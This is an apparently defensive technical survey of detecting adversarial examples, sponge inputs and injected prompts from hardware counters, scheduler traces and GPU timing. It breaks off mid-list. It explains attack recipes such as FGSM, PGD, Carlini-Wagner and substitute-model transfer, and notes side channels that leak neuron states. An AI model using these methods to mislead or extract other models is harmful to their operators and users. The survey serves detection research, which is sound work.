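# Detecting anomalous inputs to machine-learning models from hardware counters, scheduler traces and GPU timing

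## Anomalous inputs and how a detector is scored

When a neural network processes an input, the processor looks for data missing from its cache, takes one branch or another and switches between threads, while a graphics processor (GPU) runs for a certain time and draws a certain amount of power. Anyone with the right access to the machine can record some of this activity without examining the model's internals. *How Secure are Deep Learning Algorithms from Side-Channel based Reverse Engineering?* (2018) describes reading a processor's event counters while a network classifies a picture of a handwritten digit, and treats the counts as a possible leak. Researchers working on detection study whether a defender can use the same kind of information to recognize inputs made to mislead the model.

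Published results differ sharply. Paul and Zuzak (2026), in *AdvScan*, measured the power draw of two small microcontrollers and reported 40 missed attacks and no false alarms in 318,400 test inputs. Bouhlal and Brust, in *Multi-Layer Adversarial Detection for Ship Segmentation on NVIDIA Jetson Orin*, logged utilization, temperature and power on a larger board, and their detector did no better than guessing. Both results may well be right, since the machines, models and recording methods all differed. But the teams also counted different things as attacks and built their detectors from different data, and those choices affect a score at least as much as the hardware does.

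### Four kinds of anomalous input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gives a wrong output. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define two kinds for a classifier C and a valid input x with correct label C\*(x). An untargeted adversarial example is a nearby input x′ that gets any wrong label, so C(x′) ≠ C\*(x). A targeted one gets a specific wrong label t that the attacker chose beforehand, so C(x′) = t. Most work on images measures how near x′ is to x with one of three distances: the number of pixels that changed (L0), the Euclidean distance (L2), or the largest change to any pixel value (L∞). Carlini and Wagner concede that none of these matches human perception perfectly.

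Models also fail on inputs that no adversary has altered. Noise and blur degrade images in ordinary use, and *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced a benchmark of such corruptions, separate from worst-case, adversarial changes. Models can also fail on unfamiliar data, meaning inputs from a different distribution than the training data, such as printed letters shown to a network trained on handwritten digits. The network still classifies such inputs as digits. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), a digit classifier given only random noise assigned its chosen digit a probability of 91%.

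Flagging a corrupted or unfamiliar input can be useful, but it is not the same as detecting an attack, and studies do not always distinguish the two. Bouhlal and Brust classify random noise, blur, colour negatives and salt-and-pepper noise (random pixels forced to white or black) as "black-box attacks", meaning attacks that need no knowledge of the model's internals. These changes do harm their model, but none of them is chosen using information from the model, which is what allows an adversarial example to do so much damage with such a small change.

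Sponge examples are inputs designed to consume a machine's time and energy. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) contrasts them with adversarial examples, which mislead predictions. According to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), the work that introduced sponge examples aimed to keep the predicted class unchanged, and it raised energy use and latency roughly thirtyfold on some language-processing models. A sponge example can therefore succeed even when the model answers correctly. Because the attack works by creating extra work, a monitor of the machine's workload is better placed to detect it than to detect a faintly altered photograph.

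An injected prompt is text that an attacker places in a language model's input, often through a document or a tool result, to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. The text may be ordinary prose, anomalous only because of who wrote it and what instructions it contains. It need not be a slightly altered version of a clean original, so the distances above do not help describe it. Success in detecting altered images is therefore weak evidence that a hardware trace could reveal an injected prompt.

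### The attacks that the experiments use

Most of the experiments concern adversarial examples, and a handful of recipes supply nearly all of them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here x is the original image, y is its correct label, θ is the model's parameters, and J is the loss, which grows as the model's output gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction in which changing each pixel value raises the loss. FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every pixel value by the same small amount ε in that direction, in one step.

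Such a crude step works because an image has so many pixels. If a unit in the network computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m, then shifting each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign increases the sum by εmn. Each value changes by at most ε, but n can be very large. An input to the Inception v3 image classifier holds 299 × 299 × 3 numbers, about 268,000. In one example from Goodfellow and colleagues, an ε of 0.007, the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image, changes the label that the GoogLeNet network assigns to a photograph. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, an ε of 0.25 raised a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9%.

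Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and, after each one, pulls the image back to within ε of the original. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from many random starting points and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better.

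The Carlini-Wagner attack makes the size of the change part of what it minimises. It searches for the change δ that gives the lowest value of

$$\|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x + \delta)$$

where the first term is one of the three distances, f is zero or less exactly when the classifier outputs the attacker's label, and c is about the smallest weight that still lets the attack succeed. The search is slow. In comparing versions of it, Carlini and Wagner ran 10,000 gradient steps for each of 20 trial values of c. They built the attack to test defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, and theirs succeeded every time.

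*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) also looks for a small change, but it has no target label. It approximates the classifier as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label flips. In the paper's tests, the average change was about five times smaller than FGSM's.

FGSM and PGD keep the perturbation within a limit, ε, that the experimenter sets in advance, while Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool search for the smallest perturbation that fools the model. If larger perturbations to the image cause larger changes in the hardware trace, FGSM with a large ε is the easy case to detect, and a study that uses no other attack leaves the harder cases untested.

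All four methods need the model's gradients. An attacker without them can train a substitute model on the target's outputs and attack the substitute. The resulting inputs often work against the target too.

### Who would want such a detector

Paul and Zuzak consider a company that buys a device with a neural network already on it, supplied as a compiled program under a restrictive licence, such as the perception software in a car's driver-assistance camera. The buyer can feed the model inputs and read its outputs, but cannot see its weights or internal activations and can expect no help from the vendor. This rules out the many detectors that inspect activations or gradients. The buyer does own the circuit board, however, and can solder a resistor into the power line and measure the voltage across it. The vendor, or someone colluding with it, could be the attacker, which is one reason not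 to rely on a safeguard that the vendor supplies.

Other operators may have full access to the model and still want a check that runs outside its software. *AdvScan* can run on a separate chip that monitors the power line. In one mode, the system withholds each prediction until it passes the check, which adds delay. In the other, it releases predictions immediately and raises any alert afterwards, so a bad prediction can take effect before the alert.

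One objection to hardware-based detection is that an operator who controls the device can usually see the inputs too, and could examine those instead. Bouhlal and Brust tested a classifier that used only image statistics, such as texture and frequency content, and it made 20 errors on 6,000 clean and FGSM-altered pictures. Paul and Zuzak answer that methods which pre-process or transform each input take time and memory that a microcontroller cannot spare. This is a fair reply for very small devices, but it is weaker for servers, where a hardware signal is worth using only if it catches something that inspecting the input misses.

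### Reading a score

A detector gives each input a score and raises an alarm when the score is above a threshold the operator has picked. Four counts describe the outcome on a test set. Bouhlal and Brust publish these counts for a detector that checks inputs to a model that marks ships in satellite photographs. They trained the detector on statistics of the model's output and timings of its operations, then tested it on 3,000 images altered by FGSM and 3,000 clean ones.

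| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial images (3,000) | 1,733 | 1,267 |
| Clean images (3,000) | 724 | 2,276 |

The true-positive rate is the share of anomalous inputs that the detector flags, here 1,733 / 3,000, or 57.8%. The false-positive rate is the share of normal inputs that it flags, here 724 / 3,000, or 24.1%. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right, here (1,733 + 2,276) / 6,000, or 66.8%. Because the set is balanced, with as many attacks as clean images, accuracy is the average of the true-positive rate and the share of clean images that pass. A detector that flags everything would score 50% on this set, only 16.8 percentage points lower. Outside the laboratory, attacks are usually rare, so at this false-positive rate false alarms would far outnumber true ones.

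These figures all depend on the threshold, and raising it lowers both rates. The area under the curve (AUC) does not depend on any one threshold. It is the area under a plot of the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, and it equals the probability that a random anomalous input gets a higher score than a random normal one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.0. The detector in the table has an AUC of 0.710. When it used the board's own readings of load, temperature and power instead of those features, it flagged 1,430 of the altered images and 1,458 of the clean ones, and its AUC was 0.493.

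An AUC measures how well one detector handles one kind of anomaly at one strength. In the same study, the same output statistics and timings gave an AUC of 0.587 for light salt-and-pepper noise, 0.891 for heavy salt-and-pepper noise and 0.889 for PGD, a deliberate attack. Here the features responded about as strongly to heavy noise as to the attack, so a high AUC doesn't prove that a detector can recognise malicious inputs. It also doesn't prove that the signal came from hardware, because the output statistics contributed more to detection than the timings did.

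Here, "positive" means an anomalous input. Some papers on unfamiliar data, including *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), use it for a normal one. That paper reports the false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95%, which in the terms used here is the share of anomalies the detector misses when it flags 5% of normal inputs. As Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, AUC is the same under either convention if the scores are negated when the labels are swapped.

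### What the detector learned from

Bouhlal and Brust's detectors are supervised: they learn from labelled examples of both normal inputs and attacks. The team trained a separate detector for each type and strength of perturbation, using 14,000 images, half of them altered in the same way as the 6,000 test images. This design tests only whether a known attack leaves a mark in the recorded data. The chance-level result for board readings is more telling because it came under such favourable conditions. A high score would be much weaker evidence about how a detector would perform on attacks missing from its training data.

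The alternative is to fit the detector only to normal inputs and flag whatever differs from them. *AdvScan* does this separately for each class that the model can predict. Before deployment, Paul and Zuzak record power traces for normal inputs of one class, choose one trace as the template, and compute how closely each of the others correlates with it. When the model assigns a new input to that class, the system correlates the new trace with the template and runs a statistical test on the result. It raises an alarm if the p-value, roughly the chance that a normal input would produce such an unusual correlation, is below 1 in 100,000. Lowering this cutoff would reduce false alarms but let more attacks through.

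Such a detector needs no examples of attacks, so in principle a new attack is no harder for it to detect than an old one. However, it reacts to anything unusual. Paul and Zuzak acknowledge that a hardware fault, an updated model or an ageing device could set off their detector, and that an alarm does not identify its cause. Researchers also have to choose the threshold, and often which signals to record. If they make those choices after seeing how attacks score, the detector has been tuned on examples of attacks and can lose its advantage on new ones.

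## How counters, scheduler events and GPU timings are recorded

A forward pass is one run of an input through a model. When the model runs on a GPU, a program on the CPU turns the input into arrays of numbers and launches a series of GPU kernels, which are functions such as matrix multiplication. Launching a kernel only puts it in a queue, so the CPU often finishes launching kernels before the GPU finishes computing, and then waits for the result. On a machine without a GPU, the CPU does the arithmetic and usually divides each large multiplication among several threads.

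While a model runs, the processor can count events such as cache misses, the operating system can log which thread ran on which core, and NVIDIA's software can timestamp every GPU kernel. These records differ greatly in detail. *StriaTrace* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traced a language model on a server with eight GPUs. Each GPU produced about 1,600 kernel records per step, and a step took 12 milliseconds on average, or about 7.5 microseconds per record. A tool that reads the GPU's power every 10 milliseconds would get one or two readings from the same step.

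### Event counters in the processor

Most modern CPUs have a performance monitoring unit (PMU) next to each core. It contains a small set of hardware performance counters, which are registers that count low-level events. According to the guide *How to PMU*, some counters are fixed to a single event, while software can program the others to count a chosen event. Counting barely slows the running program, because the hardware does it alongside the normal work.

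On Linux, software usually reaches these registers through the perf_event_open system call, which the command-line tool perf also uses. *Perfmon2* (Eranian, 2006) describes an earlier Linux interface that could already count events for one thread or the whole system and rotate between sets of events.

The Linux manual page *perf_event_open(2)* distinguishes counting from sampling. A counting event keeps a running total, so a monitor can read it before and after a forward pass and subtract. A sampling event periodically writes a measurement to a buffer, for example after every 100,000 cache misses, which shows roughly when the misses occurred and what code was running. Each sample interrupts the program, so frequent sampling slows it down and disturbs the measurements. Counting suits a detector that uses a few numbers per input, but it doesn't record the order of events within the pass.

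A monitor can count events for one process or thread across all cores, for that process or thread only while it runs on a particular core, or for everything that runs on a core, including unrelated programs. Linux can also restrict the count to one container, and can exclude work the kernel does on the program's behalf. Counting a single thread picks up the least unrelated activity, but it can miss most of the computation because machine-learning libraries spread their work over a pool of threads. To include those threads, the monitor has to request that new threads inherit the counter or attach a counter to each one.

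The same event name can mean different things on different machines. According to the Linux manual page, "cache references" usually means accesses to the last-level cache, the last one before main memory, but this varies by CPU. On some designs the count includes prefetches, where the processor loads data before the program asks for it, and messages that keep the cores' caches consistent. Two studies that both report cache misses may therefore have counted different things. Hardware interrupts can affect the count of retired (completed) instructions, and changes in clock frequency complicate cycle counts.

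When a GPU runs the model, CPU counters cover only the code that prepares the input, launches kernels and handles the output. They don't include the GPU's cache misses or arithmetic. A result from a model running on a CPU is therefore weak evidence about the same model on a GPU, even with the same CPU and monitoring tool.

### More events than counters

A researcher who doesn't know which event will reveal an anomaly may want to record dozens, but the processor can count only a handful at once. *perf_events Frequently Asked Questions* warns that the kernel can use some of the counters itself, as its watchdog code does, and that certain events work only in certain counters.

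When the requested events outnumber the available registers, Linux multiplexes them: it counts one set for a while, then swaps in another. Perf then scales each raw count up to cover the time it missed:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{raw count} \times \frac{\text{time enabled}}{\text{time running}}$$

Time enabled is how long the monitor was set to count the event, and time running is how long the event occupied a register. Suppose a forward pass takes 20 milliseconds and the cache-miss event has a register for only 5 of them. If the register counts 60,000 misses, the estimate for the whole pass is 60,000 × 20 / 5 = 240,000.

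This is correct only if misses arrive at the same average rate during the other 15 milliseconds. In a neural network the rate can easily vary, because layers differ in size and in how they use memory. Suppose the first 5 milliseconds cause 60,000 misses and each of the three following 5-millisecond periods causes 10,000. The true total is 90,000. Counting during the first period gives an estimate of 240,000, and counting during any of the others gives 40,000. The same input on the same machine can produce estimates that differ by a factor of six, depending only on when the register counted misses.

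When events share counters, estimates are more reliable for long measurements because each event is counted during many intervals. Linux normally rotates events every few milliseconds, and a small network may finish sooner, before some events have been counted. perf marks these events as "not counted" and gives no estimate for them.

The simplest remedy is to request no more events than the processor can count at once. An experimenter who needs more can run the same input repeatedly and count a different set of events each time, but the counts then come from different runs. Related events, such as cache misses and cache references, can be placed in one group. Linux counts a group only when all its events can be counted at the same time, so both counts cover the same stretch of execution and their ratio is meaningful. If a study collects many events from a single short inference without explaining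 how, readers cannot tell how much of its data is extrapolated.

### The scheduler's record

A scheduler trace is the operating system's record of which thread ran on which core and when. On Linux, most of it comes from sched_switch, a tracepoint (a hook in the kernel) that fires at every context switch, when a core stops running one thread and starts another. Each record contains the time, the core, the identities of the outgoing and incoming threads, and the outgoing thread's state.

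The state shows whether the switch was voluntary. A thread that went to sleep to wait for a lock, a disk or a GPU gave up its core voluntarily. If the thread was still ready to run, the switch was involuntary, often because it had used up its share of time or a higher-priority thread needed the core. Another tracepoint, sched_wakeup, fires when a sleeping thread becomes ready to run. The time from then until the thread gets a core is its run-queue delay. A thread that wakes at 3.0 milliseconds and starts running at 3.4 milliseconds has a run-queue delay of 0.4 milliseconds.

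The kernel's own tracer, ftrace, writes these events to a buffer, while perf sched records them and summarizes the delays for each thread. Gregg, whose website collects examples of perf, notes that some tracing features are available only through ftrace. eBPF lets a small program run inside the kernel whenever a tracepoint fires. That program can keep a running total or a histogram, so it doesn't have to copy every event out of the kernel. If only totals matter, the perf interface can count context switches and moves between cores without recording their timing.

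Estimates of eBPF's overhead conflict. Wu and colleagues put it at 10–20% for continuous tracing, whereas Du, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *LatencyPrism*, call the kernel-level overhead extremely low and use eBPF to trace scheduling, system calls and network traffic. Both could be right, since the overhead depends on how often the hooks fire and how much work the attached program does each time.

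The bigger problem for detecting anomalous inputs is that three causes of switches have little to do with an input's content. One is the thread pool, where worker threads finish their share of a layer, may go to sleep, and wake for the next layer. This pattern depends largely on the number of layers and threads and on the library's policy for idle workers, which in an ordinary image classifier are the same for a clean picture and an altered one.

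Waiting for the GPU can also cause a context switch. After launching its kernels, the main thread often has nothing to do until the GPU finishes. Depending on a setting in CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming GPUs, the thread either sleeps, which causes a switch, or keeps checking for the result, which doesn't. The same GPU delay can therefore produce a context switch under one setting but not the other.

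The remaining cause is everything else that runs on the machine, including other customers' programs on a shared server and background threads of the serving program. Wu and colleagues give an example from vLLM, a program that serves language models and runs largely in Python. A thread in a Python process must ordinarily hold a lock to execute Python code, so only one thread can do so at a time. In one fault, a background thread that managed cached data took this lock, and the main thread stopped launching kernels until it got the lock back. The switch record for such a step would look strange even if the prompt were ordinary.

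A scheduler trace can help detect an anomalous input when the input changes the amount of work or causes a program to start other programs. An altered image that goes through the same layers with the same array sizes will probably produce a similar trace to the original.

### Timing GPU kernels

The simplest way to time work on an NVIDIA GPU is with CUDA events. The program places one marker in the queue before the work and another after it, and the GPU records a timestamp when it reaches each. The difference is the elapsed time, with a resolution of about half a microsecond. A common mistake is to use a CPU clock and stop it without waiting for the GPU. A launch returns before the kernel has finished, so the program then measures mainly how long it took to queue the work.

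CUDA events require a change to the program, and they time whatever runs between the two markers. Tools that record every kernel use CUPTI, NVIDIA's closed-source profiling library. CUPTI can report when each kernel and memory copy starts and ends, and which software calls on the CPU led to them. PyTorch Profiler and NVIDIA's Nsight Systems both use CUPTI's records. PyTorch Profiler adds the names of the model's operations and, on request, the line of Python code behind each. Bouhlal and Brust used it to get the CPU and GPU time of each operation in their ship-detection model, and the totals.

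A full kernel record also shows the gaps between kernels, which Wu and colleagues use to tell whether the CPU or the GPU is the bottleneck. If the CPU launches kernels more slowly than the GPU executes them, the GPU sits idle between kernels; otherwise, kernels run back to back. When the CPU is the bottleneck, a detector that uses only total inference time may miss a kernel that takes a few microseconds longer, because the extra time can fill an idle gap and leave the total unchanged. Individual kernel durations would still show the difference.

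Kernel names can matter as much as durations. In one case, the team found that a language model's generation step had slowed from roughly 5 to 7 milliseconds after a software update. In the trace, the name of an attention kernel, which relates each word to the text before it, had changed slightly. The new name encoded a different tile size, the size of the blocks into which the kernel divides a matrix. A faulty build script had left out the faster version, so each call took roughly 210 microseconds instead of 140, even though the inputs had not changed. A detector that had learned normal timings before the update might have flagged every input.

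### Readings for the whole device

Telemetry is much coarser. NVIDIA's management library, NVML, reports utilization, memory, power, clock speed and temperature, and the command nvidia-smi prints these readings. GPU utilization is the share of a recent period during which at least one kernel was running. A GPU can therefore show 100% while most of its arithmetic units are idle, and two kernels that do very different amounts of work can give the same reading. However often the reading is requested, the period is typically a sizeable fraction of a second, long enough to contain dozens of 12-millisecond steps.

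Tegrastats does a similar job on NVIDIA's Jetson boards, which combine a CPU and a GPU for use in robots and vehicles. Bouhlal and Brust started it just before the model processed each image, logged a line of readings every 10 milliseconds, and stopped it just after. From these lines they computed the mean and standard deviation of every reading, plus the change in GPU load and GPU power from start to end of the inference. If an inference took 30 milliseconds, the averages would come from about three lines.

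Their readings also covered the entire board, so system services, the logging tool and the model all contributed to the same numbers. The team suggests this as one reason for the chance-level results. The other is that small changes to an image may barely affect the hardware. Their experiment can't separate the two, because either one would produce the same score. They propose repeating it with tools that isolate the inference process.

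Temperature is especially unsuitable for judging single inputs. A chip takes much longer to warm up or cool down than a small model takes to run, so the temperature during one inference mostly reflects earlier work. Power responds faster, but a reading every 10 milliseconds can't show which kernel drew the power. Paul and Zuzak avoided this limit in *AdvScan* by measuring the power line of their microcontrollers directly.

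### Noise and its remedies

Repeated runs of a program take different amounts of time, even when the input stays the same. In an example from the manual page *perf stat.1*, perf runs one benchmark five times with the same input. Three runs took about 5.19 seconds, but the fourth took 5.66 and the fifth 6.19, which is 19% longer than the fastest. A detector has to find an effect that stands out from such variation, or remove the variation first.

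The first few inferences are usually slower because the software is still loading libraries, reserving memory and compiling or choosing kernels, so experimenters discard them as warm-up runs. Performance doesn't always become steady after warm-up. Bouhlal and Brust found that long sequences of inferences filled the operating system's file cache and the memory that PyTorch holds on the GPU, until the program sometimes stalled. They cleared both after each image and alternated clean and altered images, so that gradual changes would not affect one kind more than the other.

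Clock frequency is another source of noise, because processors speed up and slow down with load, temperature and power limits. Wu and colleagues list GPU clock throttling, high GPU temperature and unstable CPU frequency among the faults they diagnosed in production. A lower clock lengthens kernels that mostly do arithmetic but may barely affect those that mostly wait for memory, so one correction factor won't work for every kernel. In a laboratory, the operator can lock the clocks. On the CPU, perf also offers a cycle count that frequency scaling does not affect.

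Measurements can depend on what earlier runs left in a cache. If an experimenter runs the same picture twice, the second run may find the model's weights or the picture itself already in the cache and record fewer misses. Language-model servers also keep a much larger cache, called the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for text they have already processed. They reuse these results when a new prompt begins with the same text. Du and colleagues found that processing times for prompts of the same length varied widely in production, mainly because the amount of each prompt already in this cache varied. A long processing time may therefore mean only that nobody had recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

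Batching makes it hard to tell which input caused a signal. Servers batch requests to use the GPU efficiently, so the same kernels process many requests at once. If a batch of 64 requests takes unusually long, the kernel record alone doesn't show which request caused the delay. The work for the other 63 may also mask the effect of a single request. Laboratory studies can avoid this by running one input at a time, but a busy server would lose much of its capacity that way.

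Other programs compete with the model for cores, caches and memory. Pinning the model's threads to fixed cores prevents the scheduler from moving them away from their cached data. Other programs can still run on those cores unless the operator reserves them, and even reserved cores often share the last-level cache and the path to memory with other cores. Sharing a GPU can also have a large effect on timing. When Wu and colleagues limited the faster version of the attention kernel to 30% of the GPU's processing units, to simulate a busy device, its running time doubled from 73.7 to 147.7 microseconds.

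Averaging repeated runs can reduce the noise that remains after these precautions. Perf can repeat a command up to 100 times and report the mean and standard deviation, according to Debian's manual page. For independent random errors, averaging n runs reduces the error by a factor of √n. If single runs vary by 5% and an altered image changes the measurement by 1%, averaging 25 runs brings the error down to the size of the effect, and detecting the effect reliably takes more. Real runs are not fully independent, and averaging doesn't remove a steady drift.

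Repeating measurements can show whether an effect exists, but a deployed detector that relied on this would have to run the model 25 times for each input. Similarly, experiments that depend on locked clocks and reserved cores show that a signal is present under good conditions, which an operator with a shared server may never have. This kind of measurement noise is also a large part of the case against using hardware counters to detect malware.

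### What production tracers collect, and at what cost

StriaTrace and LatencyPrism, two Alibaba systems published in 2026, show how much an operator can record on servers that handle real traffic. Both were built to find out why a language model sometimes responds slowly. Neither paper tests its system on adversarial examples or injected prompts.

A language model first processes the whole prompt (prefill), then generates the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with one forward pass per token (decode). StriaTrace records both phases. On the CPU, it times a few dozen points in vLLM, whereas an exhaustive profiler would have to record thousands of function calls per step. Every 10 milliseconds, it also records which function each thread is executing and which thread holds the Python lock. On the GPU, it takes only the start and end times of kernels and memory copies from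 CUPTI and leaves out the software calls that preceded them.

That choice saves a lot of time. Wu and colleagues compared several tools on a 30-billion-parameter model. The table shows how much each tool increased the median time per token when the server handled at most eight requests at once, and how much data each tool wrote on the decode server.

| Tool | Increase in median time per token | Data per hour |
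|---|---|---|
| PyTorch Profiler | 83.6% | 274.9 GiB |
| Nsight Systems | 34.3% | 1,003.2 GiB |
| Scalene, sampling the CPU every 100 ms | 18.7% | about 0 |
| StriaTrace | 5.2% | 2.75 GiB |

The paper's main claim is that StriaTrace consistently adds less than 1% overhead. Its measurements support this for the CPU part alone, but for the whole system only under heavy load. The median overhead for the whole system was 0.6% with up to 256 simultaneous requests and 5.2% with eight, nearly all of the latter from GPU tracing. This is probably because each step launches a similar number of kernels however many requests share it, so a larger batch spreads the recording overhead across more requests. Tracing requests one at a time, to link measurements to individual inputs, would put the overhead at the high end of this range.

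Overhead also depends on the tool's settings. The same paper's summary of existing tools lists an overhead of 10–20% for PyTorch Profiler and Nsight Systems, well below what the team measured for time per token. The team attributes PyTorch Profiler's overhead in its test mainly to recording the full Python call stack for each operation. A detection study that uses such a profiler measures a model running noticeably slower than it would in service, so it should check that any timing difference remains when the profiler is off.

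A tracer can cause the anomalies it is meant to detect. When Wu's team first tried OpenTelemetry, a standard toolkit for collecting traces, its background thread periodically took the Python lock to package data, which sometimes stalled the main thread for more than 100 milliseconds. To avoid such stalls, StriaTrace exports its data while the CPU is waiting for the GPU.

LatencyPrism covers more layers and can attach to a running server without a restart. It can combine scheduler events from eBPF, Python function calls, kernel times from CUPTI, and readings of utilization, temperature and clock speed. Its permanent mode records only the size of the workload and a few events in the serving program, and reduces throughput by less than 0.5%. When a step takes longer than expected, the system can switch on deep tracing, which has an overhead of about 7%. A detector of anomalous inputs would probably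 need a continuous kernel or scheduler trace, which the 0.5% figure doesn't cover.

Both systems contain anomaly detectors, but these look for faults in the machine or software rather than malicious inputs. For each number of tokens, StriaTrace finds the time within which 99% of past steps finished, then fits a straight line through these values and flags any step above it. LatencyPrism uses the batch size and the amount of text the model has to consult to predict how long a decode step should take, then looks for slowdowns that the prediction doesn't explain. Both try to subtract the effect of the requests, whereas a defender trying to detect a malicious input would have to subtract the effect of the machine.

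This works well for detecting faults. StriaTrace caught every injected fault, although about 7% of its production alarms came from natural variation in the workload. Du and colleagues report that LatencyPrism caught 99.9% of anomalies in tests with injected faults, with a false-positive rate of 0.59%. Those faults included saturated processors and clocks locked at their lowest speed, which should disturb timing far more than a few changed words in a prompt.

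LatencyPrism's predictions of normal step times were off by 6% on average, even after accounting for workload size. Any effect of a prompt's wording on total step time would have to stand out against errors of that size. The detector also ignores steps that are faster than expected and averages its errors over ten steps, so it is better suited to detecting lasting faults than single odd inputs.

Some of StriaTrace's alarms were caused by the requests themselves. Some users had asked the model to penalize repeated words, which triggered slow CPU code and helped lengthen certain steps from 75 to more than 160 milliseconds. Other alarms came from mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of their many sub-networks. When too many tokens went to one GPU, it fell behind and the others had to wait. So requests can have large effects on a trace, but these effects came from harmless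 traffic.

Storage limits also make such traces hard to reuse. A server with eight GPUs generates 3.54 GiB of raw kernel data per minute, so StriaTrace keeps full kernel traces only for steps that were too slow and reduces the rest to summary figures. This leaves about 1.6% of the original volume, but it discards most of the normal traces needed to build a template of normal inputs from production data.

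## How much of an input reaches the hardware trace

Removing noise from a measurement helps only if the input changes what the machine does, and most of a neural network's arithmetic runs almost the same way for every input. *Privado* (2018), a paper on running networks inside protected memory, observes that most of the work in an image classifier is matrix multiplication between a layer's weights and its inputs. During this multiplication, the program reads the same addresses in the same order, whatever numbers they hold.

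### The same work for different pixels

A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image. At each position it multiplies every weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. Here is a 3×3 filter K that responds to thin, bright vertical lines, with two versions of one patch of a photograph:

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}-1&2&-1\\-1&2&-1\\-1&2&-1\end{pmatrix}\quad P=\begin{pmatrix}50&52&55\\50&51&53\\49&50&52\end{pmatrix}\quad P'=\begin{pmatrix}49&53&54\\49&52&52\\48&51&51\end{pmatrix}$$

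P is the original patch, and P′ is the same patch after an FGSM step that raises the filter's output by moving each pixel by 1 in the direction of its weight's sign. The filter gives −3 for P and 9 for P′. Most image classifiers then apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so the next layer receives 0 from P and 9 from P′. An attack flips the label by causing changes like this across many filters and positions.

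In both cases, the processor does nine multiplications and eight additions per pixel, on numbers from the same addresses. Over a 224 × 224 image with a padded border, that comes to 451,584 multiplications. On most processors, a multiplication takes the same time whatever the numbers are, so the running times should match too.

Some counters are poor candidates for detecting anomalous inputs. *DeepCloak* (2018), which studies how to disguise programs from counter-based profiling, points out that for a given execution path the total number of branches is constant, whether or not the program takes them. The total number of cache references is also the same whether the data come from the cache or main memory. Cache misses can vary, but often for reasons unrelated to the input.

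Dense language models use all their weights for every token. For these models, Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, assume that the duration of a forward pass depends only on the number of tokens, the number of requests and the length of text behind each request, plus noise unrelated to the cached text. If this is right, two uncached prompts of equal length should take equally long to process, even if one contains an injected instruction.

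### Where the input shows through

The ReLU step in the example is one exception. A programmer can write it as a branch that stores zero if the number is negative. The values −3 and 9 then take different paths, which *Privado* identifies as a leak. The processor may execute the same number of branch instructions for both, but the number of *taken* branches changes. The number of mispredictions, where the processor predicts the wrong path and has to discard work, can change too. Much of this variation can cancel out in a total. If an altered image switches 1,000 neurons on and 980 off, the count of taken branches shifts by only 20.

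Many implementations compute ReLU without a branch. According to *Data-Oblivious ML Accelerators using Hardware Security Extensions* (2024), accelerators commonly build activation functions into logic circuits that take the same time for every input. Rechberger's *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers* (2026) achieves something similar in software by replacing branches with bit masks. Whether ReLU affects a counter or timing measurement therefore depends on the library, the compiler and the chip, and two studies of the same network could disagree just because they used different ones.

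Code without branches can still draw different amounts of power for different inputs. X-Cube-AI, a toolkit for running networks on microcontrollers, computes ReLU by copying the number's sign bit into all 32 bits, inverting the result and combining it with the original number. The inverted mask is 32 zeros for −3 and 32 ones for 9. Both numbers take the same instructions and the same time, but different numbers of bits change state inside the chip, which alters its power draw and electromagnetic emissions. *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) used 10,000 electromagnetic recordings to determine whether each of 12 neurons was on or off in this implementation. A deployed detector gets one recording per input, although it doesn't need to identify individual neurons. Detectors that measure power or emissions, such as AdvScan and EMShepherd, may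 therefore find a signal that is absent from the counters.

Zeros are another exception. ReLU produces many of them. Ordinary dense code multiplies by zero like any other number, but some accelerators skip these multiplications to save time and energy. On such a chip, the 0 from the original patch creates no further work, while the 9 does. *SparseLock* (2023) describes attacks on these accelerators that infer a network's structure from timing and the number of non-zero values.

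Even in dense arithmetic, counter readings vary somewhat with the input. *TranScope* (2026) compared readings for inputs that were in a model's training data with those for inputs that were not. On an image model with 86 million parameters, the largest difference was in floating-point assists, which occur when the processor needs a slow internal routine to handle certain numbers, such as those extremely close to zero. The two groups' averages differed by 2.52 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.96 if readings for single inputs follow two bell curves of equal width. On a small text model, the largest differences were in counters for page-table walks, where the processor looks up where a piece of memory is located. These differences were 0.75 to 0.82 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUC of roughly 0.7 under the same assumption.

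*TranScope* also found that total cycles and total running time did not separate the groups in either kind of model. This fits the argument for constant work and suggests that an input's content can affect particular events without changing the total time. The weaker results need caution because the study listed any counter with a gap of at least half a standard deviation and a p-value up to 0.15, a lenient standard when screening many counters.

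The remaining exceptions are larger, and most of them concern language models:

- Embedding lookups: a language model stores a row of numbers for every token in its vocabulary and reads only the rows for tokens in the text. The addresses it reads therefore depend directly on the words.
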